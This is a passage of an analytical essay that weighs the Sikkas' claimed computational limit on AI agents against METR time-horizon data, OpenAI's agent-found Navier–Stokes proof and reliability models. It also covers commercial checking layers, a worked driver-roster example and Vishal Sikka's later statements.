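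METR needed new tasks because its old ones had become too easy to give precise results. For Opus 4.6, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that the old tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In January, METR (2026) had 228 tasks, 31 of them at least eight hours long. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest.

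In a reanalysis titled *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The November figure could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the rapid growth is much more certain than the horizons' exact length.

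All of these agents had tools, so the results don't show what a language model could do alone. They are still relevant to the Sikkas' theorem, which explicitly includes agents.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

Mathematics provides an even harder test. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how thick the fluid is) and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small portion of fluid, and the right side lists what causes it. The condition at the end means the fluid can't be compressed. The term (u·∇)u, in which the velocity acts on itself, can concentrate the motion in ever smaller regions, while viscosity smooths the motion out.

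For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question became one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an answer in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. An internal AI system found the proof, which shows that a flow can break down in this way under a smooth outside force.

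About 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of work for a single agent running day and night. They then spent 17 hours on formal verification, according to Cole (2026) in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof*. OpenAI released the result as a written proof and as Lean code, which lets a computer check every step. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026), researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had used leaked details of their work, which OpenAI denies.

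### Simulating a flow and proving a theorem about it

The Sikkas' list of tasks beyond a language model includes "computational fluid dynamics (e.g. Navier-Stokes)". They meant simulation, as the work they cite is about calculating a flow forward in time. OpenAI's agents therefore did not do what the paper had called impossible.

A simulation divides space into a grid and time into short steps. With 1,000 points along each side, the grid has a billion points. The velocity at each point takes three numbers, so every step produces three billion numbers. Halving the distance between the points requires eight times as many points and usually twice as many steps, so the work grows sixteenfold. No language model could practically write all this out as tokens, so an agent would run a program, as engineers do.

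A proof works differently, as a much simpler equation shows. Suppose a quantity y starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square. The solution is y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. You can confirm this solution with one line of calculus and hardly any arithmetic. A simulation that advances in ten steps of 0.1 gives y ≈ 6.1 at t = 1. Smaller steps require more arithmetic and give larger numbers, but never infinity, so the simulation doesn't settle the question.

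The Navier–Stokes proof is much longer and harder to find than this one, but it is also a finite argument that the agents could reach without calculating the flow at billions of points. The Sikkas could therefore be right that a language model can't simulate a flow by itself, but wrong to infer from this kind of task how difficult a problem an agent can solve.

### Why these results break no theorem

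Nothing OpenAI's agents did contradicts complexity theory. The N²·d limit applies to one token, and the agents wrote many. At an assumed 50 tokens per second each, they would have written about 160 billion in 88 hours. The theorems about chains of thought allow far more computation with that many tokens than with one.

The Sikkas accept that several models together can do more than one, so a defender could also argue that the work of a team of 10,000 agents is consistent with their paper. But a company can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for, so accepting this leaves little of the paper's conclusion about agents.

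Cheap checking makes such a team much more useful. Suppose each agent has only one chance in 10,000 of finding a proof, and their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 10,000 agents succeeds is about 63 percent. Without a checker, someone would then have to find the one valid proof among 9,999 plausible failures. Lean can reject the failures automatically, so the individual agents don't have to be reliable. (OpenAI's agents probably didn't work independently, so this isn't an estimate of their success rate.)

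Finally, a hardness theorem is about solving every input of a certain kind, so it doesn't rule out solving a single question such as the Navier–Stokes problem. For example, no program can decide every question in first-order logic, but a program can still prove a particular theorem, as people do.

The results contradict the low limit on what agents can do that readers took from the paper. They include a problem that defeated mathematicians for 90 years and a software task that takes an expert more than three working days. A defender can keep the theorem by restricting it to a single pass or a single short answer, but then it no longer predicts much about agents.

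### What 50 percent success leaves out

A 27-hour horizon means that an agent fails half the time on tasks that would take a human 27 hours. In 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested a simple way to estimate how much shorter a task has to be before an agent becomes dependable. In Ord's model, the agent has the same small chance of failing in each minute of that human time. This is the same idea as a constant error rate per move in the Tower of Hanoi. If H is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/H).

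For H = 27 hours, the model gives:

| Chance of success | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 27 hours |
| 80 percent | 8.7 hours |
| 90 percent | 4.1 hours |
| 99 percent | 23 minutes |
| 99.9 percent | 2.3 minutes |

Measured results suggest that a model with a constant failure rate overestimates how well agents do on short tasks. For GPT-5, the model implies an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, but METR measured 25, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. For Opus 4.5, it implies 93 minutes, but METR's figure was about half an hour.

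Data from inside OpenAI in 2026 deviate in the same direction. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. If that is the success rate at three hours, a constant failure rate implies 80 percent success at about 50 minutes. But Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that a projected 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which would be about 12 minutes. The two numbers may not describe the same model, so this is only a rough check.

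The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the failure rate were constant, an agent that tried each of these tasks six times would always succeed or always fail on only about 3 to 7 percent of them. A short task can evidently contain an obstacle that the agent can't overcome even when a longer one doesn't.

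Repeated attempts help less when some tasks fail every time. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, five attempts and a perfect checker would produce a correct result 97 percent of the time. If instead a third of the tasks always succeed, a third never do, and the rest succeed half the time, five attempts with the same checker raise the success rate from 50 percent to only about 66 percent.

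The 23-minute figure is therefore a rough and probably generous estimate. Extending METR's curve for GPT-5 to 99 percent gives about half a minute, compared with two minutes from Ord's model. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects them to grow at a similar pace to the 50 and 80 percent horizons, because those two have followed similar trends.

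Naam goes further, concluding that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. But part of the gap comes from the projection, which converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks, into METR horizons. It gives 26.7 hours for September at 80 percent success, almost the same as METR measured in November at only 50 percent. When Naam matches the projection to the model OpenAI was using, the ratio falls from 133 to 33, which is still very large. Some of the remaining gap may come from requests that nobody could fulfil. If more than a fifth of employees' requests at every length were impossible, no agent could reach 80 percent success at any length.

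### Work that a program can't score

Agents' results vary widely even within one company. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the performance as uneven.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the group's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

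In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a pattern in such results, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They accept that AI is improving quickly and may come to automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

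METR's November tests included some open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had earlier found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic test. A program may pass every automatic test and still be too badly organised for a colleague to use.

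Training probably explains much of the difference. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. A program can score a proof or a piece of code in seconds, but the value of a new research direction may take years to become clear. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

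This pattern is nearly the opposite of what the Sikkas' argument predicts. If a shortage of operations were the main obstacle, agents should do relatively well at short judgements and badly at long technical work. Yet judging a two-page philosophical argument doesn't obviously require n³ operations, while the search for the Navier–Stokes proof took an enormous amount of computation. The Sikkas were right to treat checking as important, but tasks like judging a philosophical argument lack an agreed standard of success, and extra computation doesn't provide one.

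Agents are also improving at open-ended work, though from a low level. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. The gap between performance on open-ended work and on checkable tasks can still widen if agents improve faster at the latter. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish because every result depends on human judgement.

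## What the argument means for companies that sell or use agents

In Wired, Vishal Sikka ruled out agents for nuclear power plants but said components built around a model can overcome its limits. The two statements are compatible if the first is about a model working alone. But companies rarely sell a bare language model as an agent, so a buyer needs to know which components a product has and which errors they catch.

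### The commercial interests

Sikka had a business reason to make both points, because Vianai, the company he founded in 2019, sells components of this kind. In a February 2026 keynote in India, transcribed in dig.watch's *Keynote-Vishal Sikka* (2026), he described its product as a layer that sits above language models and serves business users "while ensuring correctness". A company profile on the website YesPress calls the product hila and also lists veryLLM, an open-source toolkit from 2023 that checks the facts in a model's answers.

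The preprint cites Vianai's website among the remedies. Sikka and Sikka also thank one Vianai employee for contributing measurements and two others for advice. Alan Kay, whom Wired asked about the argument, was on the advisory board that Vianai assembled in 2019, according to YesPress. These ties don't make the proof wrong, but Kay's is a reason not to count him as an outside referee.

A fact-checking layer catches invented or misremembered facts. These errors don't come from a shortage of computation, so the layer is useful whether or not Theorem 1 is true. Vianai therefore doesn't need the theorem to justify its product, and the theorem isn't evidence that the product works.

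Harmonic, which Tudor Achim co-founded, sells a stricter kind of check. Its system, Aristotle, has a model write proofs and code in Lean, and Lean's checker rejects any invalid step. Achim told Wired that most models are already intelligent enough to plan a trip. He also considers hallucination necessary for coming up with new ideas, so he would let the model guess and rely on the checker. This works well for mathematics and exactly specified software, but Lean can't check whether a history essay is fair. Himanshu Tyagi, a co-founder of Sentient, was less satisfied with existing agents, telling Wired that dealing with hallucinations can disrupt a whole workflow and cancel out much of an agent's value.

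ServiceNow, which sells software for automating office work, says the preprint's conclusions don't apply to its agents. Amit Zavery, an executive at the company, said its agents rely less on a language model than the agents the Sikkas considered, according to Briefly's *ServiceNow boasts of better bots thanks to experience*. The company says its agents draw on 20 years of experience and 80 billion workflow instances. Zavery is right that the theorem doesn't cover work done by software other than the language model. But the sellers of almost any agent on the market, including bad ones, could make the same argument. A buyer would learn more from an agent's error rate than from the number of past workflows.

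### A work roster in three designs

Sikka and Sikka name staff scheduling as a task that often takes exponential time to solve exactly. A small example shows how much a system's design matters. Suppose a delivery depot needs eight drivers a day from Sunday to Thursday and ten on Friday and Saturday. Each driver works five days a week, with two consecutive days off. The manager wants to employ as few drivers as possible.

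The depot has 5 × 8 + 2 × 10 = 60 shifts to fill, and each driver fills five, so it needs at least 12 drivers. Twelve are enough if they take these days off:

| Days off | Drivers |
|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 2 |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | 2 |
| Wednesday and Thursday | 2 |
| Thursday and Friday | 2 |
| Friday and Saturday | 0 |
| Saturday and Sunday | 2 |
| Sunday and Monday | 2 |

On Friday only two drivers are off, so ten are working. On Monday four are off, so eight are working. Each of the 12 drivers has seven possible pairs of days off, which makes 7¹² possible rosters, or about 14 billion, but the argument above doesn't require checking them.

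In the first design, the manager asks a model for the roster and uses its answer. A good reasoning model would probably get this roster right, but the design has no check to catch a mistake. The roster has 84 entries, one per driver per day. If the model gets each entry right 99.9 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, the whole roster is right 92 percent of the time. For a depot with 200 drivers and 1,400 entries, the figure falls to 25 percent.

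Checking an agent's answer can cost far more than generating it. At $30 per million tokens, the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 5,000-token answer costs 15 cents. If a manager who earns $36 an hour spends ten minutes checking a roster from the agent, the check costs $6, or forty times as much.

In the second design, the model writes code for an exact solver, a program that finds the best solution and proves that no other is better. The code needs seven unknowns, one for each pair of days off, and seven conditions, one for each day. It doesn't get longer if there are 200 drivers instead of 12. The solver fills in the table without errors, and the manager knows whether 11 drivers would have been enough.

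The model can still describe the problem wrongly. Suppose it puts the two busy days on Saturday and Sunday. The number of shifts is still 60, so the solver again finds that 12 drivers are enough, and the result looks right. But the depot now has only eight drivers on Friday, two fewer than it needs.

In the third design, the model proposes a roster by any method, and a separate program checks it. The checker reads the daily requirements from the depot's own records and counts the drivers on each day. It confirms that everyone works five days and has two consecutive days off, and compares the number of drivers with the minimum of 12. This catches the slips in the table and the mix-up about the busy days without taking ten minutes of the manager's time. If the check fails, the model can try again.

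A checker can't make the model find a valid roster. It can confirm that 12 is the minimum only because a simple division gives that number, and with more complicated rules the depot might need a solver to find the minimum. If the same model writes the checker from the same misreading of the request, the checker will approve the mistake. Using a solver and an independent checker together costs little more than using either alone.

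Neither program would detect a missing requirement. Suppose only two of the drivers have a licence for the refrigerated van, and the manager forgot to say so. The system may give both of them Monday and Tuesday off, so the depot can't deliver frozen food on those days. The solver would still prove the roster optimal, and the checker would accept it. A dispatcher who knows the drivers would probably spot the problem. This mistake could cost the depot more than employing an extra driver, and it has nothing to do with how long the computation takes.

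### When faster coding brings modest gains

A company whose agents speed up coding may still release only a little more software, even if the agents work well, because coding is only part of the work. In an invented example, a release takes 100 hours, with 36 spent on coding and the rest on review, testing, meetings and decisions. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, a release takes about 77 hours, and the team can release 30 percent more software. Even if coding took no time, the team could release only about 56 percent more.

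Review and testing are partly computational, and better tools could speed them up. But writing a program faster doesn't increase demand for it.

### Review, reliability and cost

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, blames slow adoption on organisations, though he has an interest in not blaming the models his company sells. At the Indian summit where Sikka gave his keynote, Amodei said that AI's economic impact could be much greater even if the technology stopped improving, as The Core's *Superintelligence To Diffusion Gap* (2026) reports.

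Companies also hold agents back on purpose. According to a March talk published by Straive Talks (2026), some restrict the agent, for example to fixed data sources and at most ten steps, while others check its output with rules, simulations, a second model or a person. Human experts check the work of 74 percent of agents. The talk defends this caution because an agent that does well in a demonstration may be far from safe to rely on in a business.

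Ordinary error rates make checks necessary. In 2025 the systems engineer Utkarsh Kanwat argued that businesses need software that works at least 99.9 percent of the time, and that errors multiply over many steps. In *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*, Jacobs presents this as a mathematical constraint on agents. To meet that standard in a 20-step workflow with no checks between steps, each step would have to succeed about 99.995 percent of the time.

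Kanwat's argument is more useful to a company than the Sikkas' theorem because it deals with error rates, which the theorem does not include. A company can measure how often each step of an agent's task fails, improve the least reliable step, and add a check where a mistake would be expensive.

Cost is the only bottleneck that computation clearly contributes to. Fortune (2026) reported in June that companies' AI bills had tripled even though the price per token had fallen, because agents use far more tokens than chatbots. The article is about Sail Research, a startup that wants to reduce these costs. In July, *You just hired a million bad employees* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described "tokenmaxxing" as a brief era that had delivered the opposite of what it promised.

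In principle, complexity theory sets a minimum for some of these bills. Under the corrected version of the Sikkas' theorem, doubling the input of a problem that needs n³ steps multiplies the minimum number of tokens by about 2.8. But a company seldom has to pay for all those tokens, because an agent can hand the calculation to an ordinary program, as in the second roster design.

### Whether investors should care

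The Sikkas' theorem doesn't prove that agents are unable to do the work companies pay for, so it isn't by itself a good reason to sell AI shares. It has gaps, and even the corrected version allows a model to do more by writing more tokens. Investors need to know whether customers will pay for those tokens, which the theorem doesn't address. A task that takes more tokens also brings in more revenue for companies that sell computing power, as long as the customer still finds it worthwhile.

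Some investors expect agents to do much more than companies currently allow. In an August commentary for Fortune (2026), a venture investor wrote that a tool requiring human supervision "simply cannot compete" with a product that finishes months of work in a weekend. The investor had led large funding rounds for such products, so they had an interest in their success. For the depot, supervision would have been worth paying for, because only someone who knew the drivers could have caught the missing licences.

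Business Today (2026) reported that India's IT index had fallen about 15 percent in February 2026, a few weeks after the preprint made headlines, as investors worried that agents could automate complex work inside companies. Asked about the sell-off, Sikka declined to comment on share prices but said that the disruption of repetitive software work was real.

### What Sikka has said since January

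Sikka was much more enthusiastic about AI in his February keynote than in his January interview. He described a friend from Stanford who had used an AI coding tool to rebuild a public service alone in 14 days, when the original had taken 15 engineers nine months. Sikka put the gain at more than 250-fold, which is about right, since nine months of work by 15 people is roughly 4,100 person-days. But the friend already had a working service to copy, which saves much of the effort of deciding what to build. Sikka also called the friend a genius and said that not everyone would gain as much.

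In another of Sikka's examples, a distributor of home goods used Vianai's product to simulate scenarios and decided within days to leave a country. The customer said this would previously have taken a year and required consultants. The example is evidence that the product sped up the decision, but Sikka didn't say whether the decision turned out well.

Sikka also gave warnings in the keynote, though he didn't mention computational complexity. He called hallucinations one of the main issues blocking the use of AI in companies, and said people could make swarms of agents do "completely reckless things". He returned to nuclear power, this time as an encouraging example. People have spent more than 80 years making it safe, he said, and they can and must do the same with AI.

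Sikka is co-founder and chief executive of Hang Ten Systems, which launched in June and uses agents to help build and manage business software. Channel Dive reports that it raised $32 million from Mayfield and Aramco Ventures. Its customers include Fresenius and Siemens Energy, according to Business Today's *It is time to ride this wave* (2026). Channel Dive quotes Sikka as writing that AI code generation had "materially cut" the cost and time of building advanced software for companies. Mayfield's Navin Chaddha, who led the investment, recalls in *Rebuilding Enterprise Software for the Agentic Era* (2026) that Sikka's vision of an "agentic AI era" won the firm over immediately.

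A year earlier, Sikka and Sikka had called writing and checking software an especially pertinent case of their limit. The new company, Hang Ten, makes sense only if agents can do a large share of the programming, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can never be reliable. Hang Ten doesn't contradict the preprint outright, because it also relies on human experts and the preprint recommends composite systems.

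In September, Sikka dismissed warnings that AI could end humanity. Business Today's *AI ending humanity is nonsense* (2026) quotes him as saying of the people in "elite frontier labs" who make such statements, "Who knows what the reasoning for that is". In February he had called AI safety "an existential issue", though people often use that phrase loosely. Neither remark shows whether he still believes the theorem, since he could consider AI harmless or fear reckless agents whether or not he accepts it.

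Sikka doesn't appear to have withdrawn the preprint. In his keynote, he defended its practical advice that companies should understand a model's limits and build systems to overcome them, but he didn't repeat the claim that the limits are mathematically inevitable.
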